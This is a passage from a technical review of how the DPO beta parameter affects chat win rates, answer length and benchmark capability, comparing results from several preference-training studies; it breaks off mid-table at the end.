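Odds are a better scale than win rates for comparing the two ends of the sweep, because the length correction works on log-odds and the same change in log-odds moves a win rate by fewer points near 5% than near 20%. As β fell from 0.80 to 0.01, the raw odds of winning rose by a factor of 5.3 and the length-controlled odds by a factor of 3.4. On a log scale, about 73% of the raw gain remains after the correction. These figures are rough because AlpacaEval averages probabilities, not log-odds, across prompts.

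The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. A ratio above 1 means that the correction helped the model, which normally happens when its answers are shorter than those of the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. The correction nearly doubles the odds for the SFT model. The ratio then falls almost steadily as beta decreases, reaching 1.10 at β = 0.01. Most likely, answers grew longer as beta fell and ended up close to GPT-4 Turbo's length. However, AlpacaEval fits the judge's sensitivity to length separately for each model, so a change in that sensitivity could also change the ratio. Testing the length explanation would require the answer lengths themselves.

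In the sweep, longer answers probably contributed to the raw gain in win rate, but most of the gain remains after the standard length correction. The correction doesn't account for style, so the remaining gain isn't necessarily due to better content.

### Length measured directly

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogue data and on the TL;DR Reddit summaries, with betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Each standard run lasted one epoch. They sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts and had GPT-4 compare each answer with the preferred one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order.

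On both datasets, average answer length rose as beta fell, despite the small length bias in the training pairs. The longest answers were much longer than any in those pairs, so the models were not simply copying the length of the preferred answers.

To find out where the extra length came from, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward that their β = 0.1 models assigned to answers. On answers from the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. The pattern was similar at other betas. The correlation with length thus appears mainly when the model extrapolates beyond its training pairs, so a small length bias in the dataset does not ensure that answers will stay short.

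Next they added a length penalty to the loss. In the notation used earlier, the expression inside σ becomes

$$\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so both log-ratios are zero. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression equals 1, and σ of its negative, which weights the gradient, is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one therefore count for more.

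With the penalty, low-beta models wrote answers of about the same average length as ordinary models with β = 0.5, yet they won significantly more often. The improvement was close to 20% on the dialogue data and close to 15% on the summaries. (The paper gives the betas of these penalised runs as 0.05 and 0.01. No model in the experiment had a beta of 0.01, so the second value is probably a misprint for 0.1.)

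The models in this comparison differ in more than beta, since the low-beta models had the penalty and the β = 0.5 models did not. The lower beta probably accounts for most of the 15% to 20% increase in win rate, because adding the penalty at a fixed beta raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant.

GPT-4, the judge, is known to favour long answers, but the penalised models lost much of their extra length with almost no drop in win rate. In this experiment, low beta produced both longer answers and higher win rates, but the higher win rates did not depend much on the extra length.

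Park and colleagues also found that KL divergence correlated only weakly with length. The penalised low-beta models had drifted further from the reference than the β = 0.5 models without writing more, so they must have learned something else, though it is unclear from the data what that was.

One published example shows how poor the extra text can be. A user deciding whether to rent a moving truck asks whether anyone can drive one. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model, with β = 0.1, suggests renting one from a petrol station, recommends buying a driver's manual, discusses how many trips two couches would take, and finishes with the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. The model with the length penalty replies in two sentences that the driver needs a licence and two and a half years of experience. Park and colleagues chose their examples to show the penalty at its best, so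 this one is not typical.

Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs with β = 0.1 over two epochs, one with standard DPO and one with a length penalty. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the standard model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked then, while its answers kept getting longer and its KL divergence kept rising. The model with the length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the standard model, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and answers not much more than half as long. The researchers suggest that standard DPO learns the easy feature, length, first and then fails to learn the harder ones.

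The findings come from one small model, very short texts and only 256 prompts. The lengths also match only on average. A model can write the same total number of tokens but distribute them differently across prompts, and that alone may lead a judge to prefer its answers.

Length growth may be milder on UltraFeedback. In a smaller experiment, Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on that dataset with β = 0.1. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.92 after SFT to 6.48 after DPO, while its answers grew only from 252 to 276 tokens. The length penalty made no real difference, with answers of 269 tokens and a score of 6.50. They tested only this beta, so the experiment doesn't show how fast answers would have grown at β = 0.01.

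### Searches that also vary the learning rate

A developer choosing beta must also choose a learning rate and a number of epochs. Ahrabian and colleagues searched over all three at once, in a study that used roughly 86,000 GPU hours in total. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness preferences and tested it on prompts from a different set. They scored the answers with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which rates each answer without comparing it to another.

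Between 0.01 and 0.5, lower betas reached higher scores, but their scores also varied more from run to run. Ahrabian and colleagues concluded that β = 0.05 offered the best balance of performance and stability. The variation at each beta comes from the learning rate and the number of epochs, so it largely reflects how much a bad choice of those settings can hurt scores. Their learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2 to 40 times the rate Qu and colleagues used. A higher beta, which holds the model closer to the reference model, probably offers some protection against a learning rate that is too high. That protection matters less with a small, well-tested learning rate, which may be why β = 0.01 looks so much better in Qu and colleagues' study.

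Their best standard DPO model beat the SFT model on 60.7% of prompts and the chosen answers in the test data on 77.1%. The best length-normalised model did about as well:

| Measure | Best standard DPO | Best length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Win rate against chosen answers | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 120 | 101 |
| KL divergence from SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 |

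In a direct comparison scored by the reward model, length-normalised and standard DPO each won almost half the time. Length normalisation thus reduced tokens by about a sixth and drift by a quarter without lowering the score. It also made the search easier, because most of the best normalised runs had betas between 1.0 and 2.0, and their scores varied less than those of standard DPO. These betas are equivalent to roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in standard DPO, so both versions of the loss did best with a weak constraint toward the reference model.

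The benefit was smaller outside the best runs. Among the top 25% of settings, the normalised models produced more very long answers than standard DPO. Among the top 10%, standard DPO had the lower KL divergence because many of its runs had failed to learn much beyond the SFT model. A low average KL divergence in a hyperparameter search can therefore mean that many models changed little during training. The study also limited answers to 256 tokens, which would hide the worst cases of length growth.

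Chat win rates can rise without longer answers. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, ran standard DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, with four betas from 0.005 to 0.1 and four learning rates. The best of the 16 runs raised the raw win rate by 15.7 points, from 28.8% to 44.5%, and the length-controlled win rate by even more, 17.9 points, from 28.5% to 46.4%. Its answers averaged 1,933 characters, slightly fewer than the starting model's 1,976.

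Picking the best of 16 runs on the same benchmark inflates the score somewhat, but by far less than 16 points. The difference from Park's results more likely comes from the starting model. Meta's chat model already wrote answers nearly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so it had little to gain from writing more. A model fresh from SFT on UltraChat tends to write much shorter answers, and a lower beta lets it lengthen them. The size of the length effect in a beta sweep therefore depends on the SFT model as well as the preference pairs.

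These searches also matter for the many papers that introduce a rival to DPO. Qu and colleagues found that SimPO scored 19.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for DPO with a length penalty and 19.2% for plain DPO at β = 0.01. These differences are well within the standard error. At β = 0.1, plain DPO would have scored 8.7%, and both rivals would have appeared to more than double DPO's win rate.

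*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven related losses, trying at least six betas and four learning rates for each. Once every method was tuned, none clearly beat DPO, and previously reported advantages often disappeared. ORPO and ASFT originally had no beta, and adding one improved both (β = 1 gives the original loss). A claim that some method beats DPO is hard to interpret unless beta was also tuned for the DPO baseline, over a range that reaches 0.01 or below.

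### When the lowest beta is not the best

The best beta in the five-run sweep was the lowest one tested, so the sweep cannot show where the gains end. The adaptive runs in the same paper reach lower betas. In those runs, Qu and colleagues tried eight targets for the product of beta and the average margin, so a lower target means a lower beta for any given margin.

| Target $z^*$ | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled (%) | Qwen3-8B, length-controlled (%) |
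|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| 0.60 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.50 | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| 0.45 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.40 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.35 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| 0.30 | 14.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.20 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.01 | 19.2 | 17.2 |

The Llama model improves as the target is lowered to 0.40, then drops sharply below that. At 0.20, it does worse than the SFT model, which scored 6.8% without any preference training. The Qwen model also peaks, but then declines much more gradually and stays ahead of plain DPO even at the lowest target.

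The table gives targets rather than betas, but the betas can be roughly estimated. Plain DPO with β = 0.01 ended with an average margin of about 65 on Llama. If the margin was at least that large in the adaptive runs, a target of 0.40 implies a final beta of about 0.006 or less, and a target of 0.20 implies 0.003 or less. The true values may be much lower after a collapse, because a lower beta can let margins grow, which makes the controller lower beta again. The stability analysis in *LSC-DPO* treats the margins as given, so it doesn't rule out this feedback loop.

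For Llama, the best fixed beta under these training conditions is probably not far below 0.01. Another comparison suggests that win rates change fairly little around that value. Qu and colleagues ran three fixed schedules that moved beta from 0.01 to the value at which the adaptive run finished. The schedules scored 19.1%, 19.7% and 20.3%, against 19.2% for a constant 0.01. None of these differences is larger than the typical standard error.

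A drop in win rate at very low beta is consistent with the over-optimisation results in the previous section. In the adaptive runs, the beta at which win rate drops sharply differs between two models of the same size trained with the same data and recipe. A beta borrowed from another model is therefore safer somewhat above that model's optimum than exactly at it.

With some preference data, even a beta well above 0.01 can be low enough to do harm. *Antislop* (2025) tested betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 when using DPO to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases. At β = 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but DPO suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At lower betas, writing quality dropped markedly.

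Those pairs did not specifically reward good writing, so there was no reason to expect a lower beta to improve it. The UltraFeedback pairs reward roughly what AlpacaEval measures, so a lower beta moves the model toward answers the judge rates higher. The rule that a lower beta gives a higher win rate depends on this agreement between the preference data and the test.

### The same models under another judge

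UltraFeedback's ratings and AlpacaEval 2's judgments may agree more closely than they should, because the ratings come from a GPT model and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. A model trained with a low beta could therefore learn preferences specific to OpenAI's 2023 models and score well on AlpacaEval 2, even if a different judge would rate it no higher than before.

Qu and colleagues found some evidence for this almost by accident. They had considered adding Arena-Hard to their benchmarks, but OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as its judge in earlier papers. To see how a newer judge would behave, they took the Llama-3-8B base-model checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO and had GPT-4.1 score them on two versions of the benchmark. All eight preference-tuned models scored below the SFT model, on both versions. These are some of the results:

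| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| DPO with length penalty | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7 | 0.5 |

CPO and SLiC-HF are two other methods that learn from preference pairs. The opponent is an early version of GPT-4 in the first column and OpenAI's o3-mini in the second. The 95% intervals extend at most about two points either way, so sampling error does not explain the ten-point gap between the SFT and DPO models.

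The version of DPO with a length penalty did slightly worse than standard DPO, so length alone doesn't explain the result. If GPT-4.1 had marked the DPO model down only for padding, the version with the penalty should have done better.

The prompts may also explain the decline, since Arena-Hard consists largely of difficult technical questions and the released DPO model had lost almost eight points on GSM8K. But when Chen and colleagues tested their best DPO model on Arena-Hard version 0.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, its score rose from 26.3% to 42.9% and its answers shortened from 589 tokens to 525. They used a different starting model and a different judge, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

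The re-judged scores also call for caution because the SFT model's 26.4% is practically the same as the 26.3% that Chen and colleagues report for Meta's chat model before DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Meta's model is far stronger, with a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% against 6.8% for the SFT model that Qu and colleagues trained with the same kind of recipe. Either GPT-4.1 rates plain SFT answers much higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, or something in the new set-up, such as the chat format, affected the checkpoints unequally. Running both judges on the same answers would have distinguished between these explanations, but the old judge is no longer available. Qu and colleagues conclude only that scores from the new set-up may not be comparable with earlier ones, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

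This test did not vary beta, but it does allow a rough comparison of a high and a low setting. The SFT model can stand in for the strongest possible anchor, because an infinitely high beta would leave the model identical to its reference. The DPO checkpoint, which came from a search over betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, represents a weak anchor. It beats the SFT model by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but loses to it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If the re-judging is sound, the Arena-Hard win rate cannot keep rising as beta falls across the whole range, though a moderately anchored model might still beat both.

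Ahrabian and colleagues also found higher scores at lower beta using a reward model as the judge. Park and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge and human-labelled training data, found an advantage for low beta when answer length was matched. The benefit is therefore not limited to AlpacaEval 2 or to training labels from a GPT model. However, all these judges predate GPT-4.1, and none of the studies had people compare models trained at different betas. The most useful next test would be an inexpensive one in which GPT-4.1, and ideally some human raters, compared the answers of the five models from the sweep with those of their SFT model. If the model with β = 0.01 still came out ahead, the Arena-Hard result would look specific to that benchmark or to the released checkpoints. If the order reversed, much of the 12.6-point gain would be due to the choice of judge.

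## Experiments that score chat and capability on the same models

Low betas raise chat win rates, at least with judges from the GPT-4 era. It is less clear whether the same models lose benchmark accuracy, because most studies either vary beta and measure only chat or only capability, or measure both at a single beta. The few experiments that come close to varying beta and measuring both don't show capability falling steadily as chat quality rises. At β = 0.01, benchmark scores stayed level or rose when 8-billion-parameter models were trained for a single pass over the data with a small learning rate. Scores fell in small models, in long runs and at high learning rates.

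### Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy or by win rate

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The paper mainly studies its own method, MMPO, and uses DPO as a baseline. Najafi and Fyshe trained four models that had already been through SFT: SmolLM2 135M and 360M, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B. The preference data combined UltraFeedback with about 12,000 pairs from Orca DPO Pairs. They trained each model with DPO for five epochs at each beta of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 and scored it after every epoch, which gives 15 DPO checkpoints per model.

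The capability score is the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and MathQA (maths word problems with answer options). The chat score is the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts against each model's own SFT version, so 50% means no improvement. This win rate is averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Including a judge from outside OpenAI is useful because it is unclear whether low-beta gains are specific to OpenAI's models.

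The table compares the most accurate DPO checkpoint with the one that won most often.

| Model | Most accurate checkpoint: accuracy, win rate (%) | Highest win rate: accuracy, win rate (%) | Accuracy given up | Win rate gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.05, 6.21 | 32.79, 16.29 | 0.26 | 10.08 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.62, 57.06 | 35.00, 71.80 | 1.62 | 14.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.67, 46.57 | 43.74, 51.45 | 3.93 | 4.88 |
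| Llama 3 8B | 59.19, 64.01 | 57.40, 64.53 | 1.79 | 0.52 |

The "accuracy given up" column can't be negative, because the first checkpoint is defined as the most accurate of the 15. The column would show some loss even if accuracy and win rate were unrelated. But chance alone probably doesn't explain losses of 1.6 to 3.9 points. Given the test sizes, the sampling error of a ten-test average should be about 0.4 points, and less when comparing two models on the same questions.

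The 360M model shows the clearest trade-off. Its best win rate came after one epoch at β = 0.01, but that checkpoint was 1.6 points less accurate than the most accurate one. With further training at the same beta, the win rate fell gradually to 53.2% by the fifth epoch. This looks like the over-optimisation that theory predicts when anchoring is weak and training is long.

For the 8B model, the trade-off nearly vanishes. The checkpoint with the highest win rate scored only half a point above another checkpoint from the same runs, far less than the sampling error, which can be as much as 1.8 points with 805 prompts. The other checkpoint was 1.8 points more accurate, so a developer who chose by win rate alone would have lost that accuracy for no measurable gain in chat.

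The other two models are less informative about beta. DPO made the 135M model much worse than its SFT version at every checkpoint. The 1B model barely beat its SFT version even at its highest win rate, which came late in training at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01, its win rate fell from about 44.7% to 11.8%.

The learning rate is a likely cause. Najafi and Fyshe used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for DPO on both of these models, 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the 360M model and 10⁻⁵ on the 8B model. Qu and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their five-run beta sweep. The rates for the two Llama models aren't directly comparable with that, because Najafi and Fyshe trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, trains small added matrices and usually needs a higher learning rate. But they trained all the weights of the 135M model at 5 × 10⁻⁴, and it did worst.

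They chose the learning rate from runs at β = 0.1, using reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward ranks the chosen answer first. They then compared betas by the same measure, and 0.01 scored highest for every model, including the 1B model that collapsed at that value. A model can evidently rank other models' answers correctly without writing good ones itself.

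Najafi and Fyshe chose the best checkpoints from all betas and epochs together, so the table doesn't show how much of each loss comes from weak anchoring and how much from extra training. Five epochs on these data amount to nearly 2,900 updates, about six times as many as in the runs by Qu and colleagues. For the 8B model, LoRA changed only the attention projections, which probably limited the damage a low beta could do.

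These tests may not show the largest losses because none of them required a model to write out a solution or a program. Meng and colleagues found that GSM8K scores can fall sharply while MMLU scores hold steady, so a multiple-choice average could miss such a drop.

MMPO was much less sensitive to beta than DPO, largely because of how it uses beta. It multiplies the reference model's log-probabilities by beta, adds a constant and rescales the results to between 0 and 1 within each batch. Whatever the value of beta, the rescaled term adds at most 1 to the score, while the other part of the score, the log-probability of the whole answer, often runs to hundreds. The result therefore doesn't show that weak anchoring is safe. MMPO kept more accuracy than DPO on the smallest model, perhaps because its loss also directly raises the likelihood of the answers, much as SFT does. On the 8B model, DPO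 was better on both measures.

### One epoch at a low beta

The low-beta models that did well on AlpacaEval 2 also maintained their benchmark performance. Qu and colleagues scored the models from their main comparison on six benchmarks. Their main DPO setting was β = 0.01, with one epoch of training on UltraFeedback.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, SFT → DPO | Qwen3-8B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.54 → 63.15 | 75.99 → 76.54 |
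| ARC-Challenge | 60.24 → 64.51 | 67.49 → 68.69 |
| HellaSwag | 81.30 → 83.14 | 80.17 → 81.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.50 → 53.12 | 53.87 → 57.39 |
| WinoGrande | 74.43 → 75.14 | 75.85 → 76.01 |
| GSM8K | 49.20 → 54.97 | 82.18 → 84.46 |
| Average | 62.20 → 65.67 | 72.59 → 74.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 6.8 → 19.2 | 8.5 → 17.2 |

All twelve benchmark scores rose. Several of the increases are too small to mean much on their own, such as Qwen's 0.16 points on WinoGrande (a test of common-sense pronoun resolution), but there is no sign that the chat gain came with a loss of capability on these tests.

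Qu and colleagues didn't publish benchmark scores for their runs at β = 0.05 to 0.80. The SFT model can stand in for the high-β end, since its chat scores were practically the same as those of the β = 0.80 run. On that assumption, lowering β from a very high value to 0.01 improved both chat and capability. Capability might have been higher still at a value in between.

Their adaptive method gives a rough third data point, because its best runs probably ended at betas of about 0.006 or less on Llama and 0.007 or less on Qwen. These runs beat plain DPO at 0.01 on chat, while average capability went from 65.67 to 65.50 on Llama and from 74.06 to 74.07 on Qwen, and GSM8K changed by one point or less. On these six tests, then, a slightly lower beta caused no clear loss of capability. The same scores would be useful for the Llama run with the lowest target, whose win rate fell below that of the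 SFT model.

Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, and none involves code. Any argument about written reasoning depends mostly on GSM8K, and GSM8K results conflict badly between studies.

### Conflicting GSM8K results

Qu and colleagues followed the training setup of Meng and colleagues, with the same base model, SFT data and preference data. Yet after DPO on Llama-3-Base, the GSM8K score fell by almost eight points in Meng's study and rose by almost six in Qu's. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance can't account for a gap of more than 13 points between the two changes.

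The scoring procedure is one possible cause of the DPO checkpoint's apparent loss in mathematics. Qu and colleagues ran released checkpoints from the earlier study through their evaluation and report results very close to their own, but do not give the scores. If that check included the DPO checkpoint, the apparent loss came largely from how the earlier evaluation prompted the model or read its answers.

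More evidence for this comes from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, which reports a GSM8K score of 75.06 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any further training, more than six points above the 68.69 that Meng and colleagues reported. DPO at β = 0.1 on UltraFeedback then raised the score only to 75.59, whereas Meng and colleagues found a 19-point drop after DPO on this model. Scoring may not explain all of the difference in DPO's effect, because the two studies used different preference data and may have used different beta values.

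The same paper also rescored a SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had trained from this starting point and released. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 43.4%, while its GSM8K score fell about two points to 72.93. It also lost about two points on MMLU and about three on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. SimPO isn't DPO, but a model can evidently improve a lot at chat without losing much ability in school mathematics.

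Some benchmark losses are real, however. In Qu and colleagues' Llama results, DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty scored 39.58 on GSM8K, almost ten points below the SFT model and fifteen below plain DPO. The penalised and unpenalised versions were indistinguishable on AlpacaEval 2. With Qwen, the penalised version instead gained two points on GSM8K. The evaluation was the same for all the models, so something about the Llama run caused the fall.

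GSM8K scores can move by ten points or more after changes that barely affect chat benchmark scores, so a drop in one DPO model's score is poor evidence about beta. Researchers would need to test several betas with the same scoring procedure, preferably with more than one seed, and check whether the wrong answers contain bad arithmetic or just a final number in an unexpected format.

### A beta sweep with a modified loss

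*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* proposes a method called SamPO and reports a sweep that measures chat scores, answer length and capability together. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens in each answer. SamPO's only change is to add up the log-ratios of an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer, with that number set by the length of the shorter one. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, SamPO uses 200 tokens from each, so the chosen answer's extra length alone can't enlarge the reward.

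The sweep started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for one epoch on UltraFeedback at each beta.

| Measure | Start | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 22.92 | 33.12 | 29.99 | 29.06 | 28.46 | 26.71 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 22.57 | 24.81 | 27.55 | 27.88 | 28.22 | 26.71 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 421 | 317 | 396 | 420 | 422 | 424 |
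| GSM8K | 75.06 | 76.42 | 77.79 | 76.88 | 76.35 | 77.03 |
| MMLU | 63.85 | 63.52 | 63.71 | 63.94 | 63.77 | 63.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.47 | 41.37 | 39.05 | 39.17 | 37.70 | 37.58 |
| IFEval | 49.40 | 45.56 | 47.36 | 48.20 | 47.12 | 47.72 |

The length-controlled win rate falls steadily as beta rises, while the raw win rate peaks at 0.3. The difference comes from answer length. At β = 0.01, the model wrote about a quarter less than before training. This lowered its raw win rate, because the judge is biased toward long answers, but helped its length-controlled rate, which corrects for that bias. At 0.1 and above, answer length barely changed, as expected when a high beta keeps the model close to its starting point.

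SamPO gave short answers at low beta, whereas Park and colleagues found that standard DPO gave longer ones. SamPO removes much of the loss's bias toward length, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already wordy. A lower beta amplifies whatever the model learns from the loss, which here apparently included brevity.

Scores on mathematics and knowledge show no trend with beta. GSM8K varies by about 1.4 points across the five betas, roughly one standard error, and MMLU by 0.4. TruthfulQA improves by 3.8 points from β = 0.5 to β = 0.01. On IFEval, every trained model scores below the starting model, and the lowest beta scores lowest. But the test has only 541 instructions, so the 2.2-point difference between the highest and lowest betas could be chance. On these results, the 6.4-point gain in length-controlled win rate came with at most a small loss of precision in following instructions.

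It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary DPO. Randomly sampling tokens shrinks the summed log-ratios whenever the answers differ in length, so a given beta doesn't have quite the same strength as in standard DPO. The sweep also has only one run per beta, but a separate three-epoch test of an iterative version of SamPO with three seeds gave length-controlled win rates within about 1.1 points of one another and GSM8K scores within half a point, which suggests that the main chat trend is real.

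For standard DPO, the paper reports results only at β = 0.1, where both chat and capability scores improved. Training Tulu 2 13B, an older Ai2 model, for three epochs on UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled win rate from 10.0% to 15.0%. GSM8K rose from 40.6 to 43.4, IFEval from 37.2 to 43.2, and MMLU by half a point. Answers grew from 262 to 372 tokens.

Changing the preference pairs had a much larger effect than any change of beta in the SamPO sweep. The researchers kept beta at 0.1 and trained the same Tulu model on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second.

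| Pairs used for DPO | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 55.86 | 38.68 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 54.87 | 30.48 |

With an IFEval score of 6, the model could barely follow checkable instructions, yet its MMLU score fell by only one point. The model trained with SamPO on the same short-answer pairs scored 33.93 on IFEval and 41.70 on GSM8K, so most of the collapse came from the way standard DPO handles responses of unequal length. A moderate beta didn't prevent harmful training pairs from damaging the model.

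Programs produced most of these scores, but 30 annotators also marked answers from the paper's 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. After DPO, the share of acceptable answers rose from 81.3% to 85.3% in reading comprehension and from 69.5% to 73.3% in logical reasoning, but fell from 59.1% to 57.4% in role-play. With 500 to 1,000 items per category, these changes are not far outside sampling error. If anything, they count against the idea that preference training improves conversation but weakens reasoning.

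### When a lower beta improves mathematics

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of capability scores at different beta values. It studies losses that use many answers per prompt and includes ordinary pairwise DPO for comparison. It doesn't measure chat win rates, but its results matter here because the models had to write out solutions to hard mathematics problems and produce working code.

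They took prompts from the preference data behind Ai2's Olmo 3, generated answers with 16 different models and scored them with a reward model. The eight best answers to each prompt formed the chosen group and the eight worst formed the rejected group. For pairwise DPO, they picked one answer at random from each group. They trained for one epoch, or 1,139 updates, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, using a length-normalised loss with betas of 2, 5, 10 and 15. For a 300-token answer, these correspond to standard betas of about 0.007 to 0.05, so all four settings anchor the model only weakly to the reference model.

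These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at the end of training. The mathematics average covers six tests, including MATH500 and recent AIME competition problems. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval+ adds stricter checks to HumanEval.

| Measure | SFT | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
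| Mathematics average | 32.0 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 37.7 |
| MATH500 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| BBH | 46.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.6 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 |

Math scores rise each time beta is lowered, by 8.6 points in total. Scores for knowledge, code and instruction following barely change. The slightly higher HumanEval+ scores at high beta are probably noise, since the benchmark has only 164 problems. The 20-point jump on BBH between β = 5 and β = 2 looks too abrupt for a gradual change in reasoning ability. It is at least as likely that the model began giving answers in a format the scoring program could read.

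The mathematics result fits the theory well. A strong reward model had separated the good answers from the bad ones in these pairs, across a broad mix of prompts, so there is little reason to expect weak anchoring to hurt mathematical ability.

Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model that Leng and colleagues put through SFT themselves, behaved differently. Its final mathematics average stayed between 20.3 and 21.8 at all four betas, a little above the SFT model's 19.5. Instruction following got worse at low beta, with IFEval falling from 66.7 at β = 10 to 59.5 at β = 2, below the SFT model's 62.5. MMLU-Pro was also about three points lower at β = 2 than at β = 10. HumanEval+ rose from 32.8 after SFT to between 56 and 59 at every beta. With the same preference data and loss, the best beta was low for one model and fairly high for the other.

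The loss has an extra ingredient that complicates any conclusion about anchoring. Leng and colleagues added a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer, as SFT would:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\delta)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here δ is the difference between the two length-normalised log-ratios, and α was 1 in the main runs. Beta scales the preference term but not the likelihood term, so here it also sets the balance between them, and Adam can't cancel beta's effect on step size.

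The preference term pushes δ upward with strength βσ(−βδ). At the start, when δ is zero, the strength is 1 at β = 2 and 7.5 at β = 15. When δ reaches 0.5, the strength is 0.54 at β = 2 but only 0.008 at β = 15. In a high-beta run, the preference term therefore has a strong effect early on, but the likelihood term later drives nearly all of the training. The final mathematics average of 37.7 at β = 15 is close to the 39.7 that Leng and colleagues got by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. Part of the apparent benefit of a low beta may be that the preference term stays active for longer.

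The Olmo gains don't come mainly from the likelihood term, since DPO at β = 2 without it still raised the mathematics average from 32.0 to 42.8. The term mattered much more for Gemma, whose mathematics average fell to 10.8 and HumanEval+ score to 28.2 without it, both below the SFT scores. Leng and colleagues tested DPO without the term only at β = 2, so their results don't show whether a higher beta would have prevented Gemma's drop as effectively as the term did.

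The group losses give another reason not to draw a general rule about β. Three of the four did best on Olmo's mathematics tests at β = 2 or β = 5. The fourth, which compares the average reward of the eight chosen answers with that of the eight rejected ones, scored 46.5 at β = 2 and 50.4 at β = 10. Without the likelihood term, the same loss at β = 2 produced a model that scored zero on every mathematics test.

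### Logic scores that rise and fall with beta

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) argues that capability can change abruptly as beta varies. Pollanen tested 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B). Like some other authors, Pollanen describes beta the other way round, with a higher value meaning stronger "alignment pressure".

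In place of standard benchmarks, most of the results use 14 hand-made probes: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resistance to false claims and two on negation. Each compares the average log-probability per token of a right and a wrong continuation, and a positive score means that the model prefers the right one. These are some of the results for Mistral:

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Negation |
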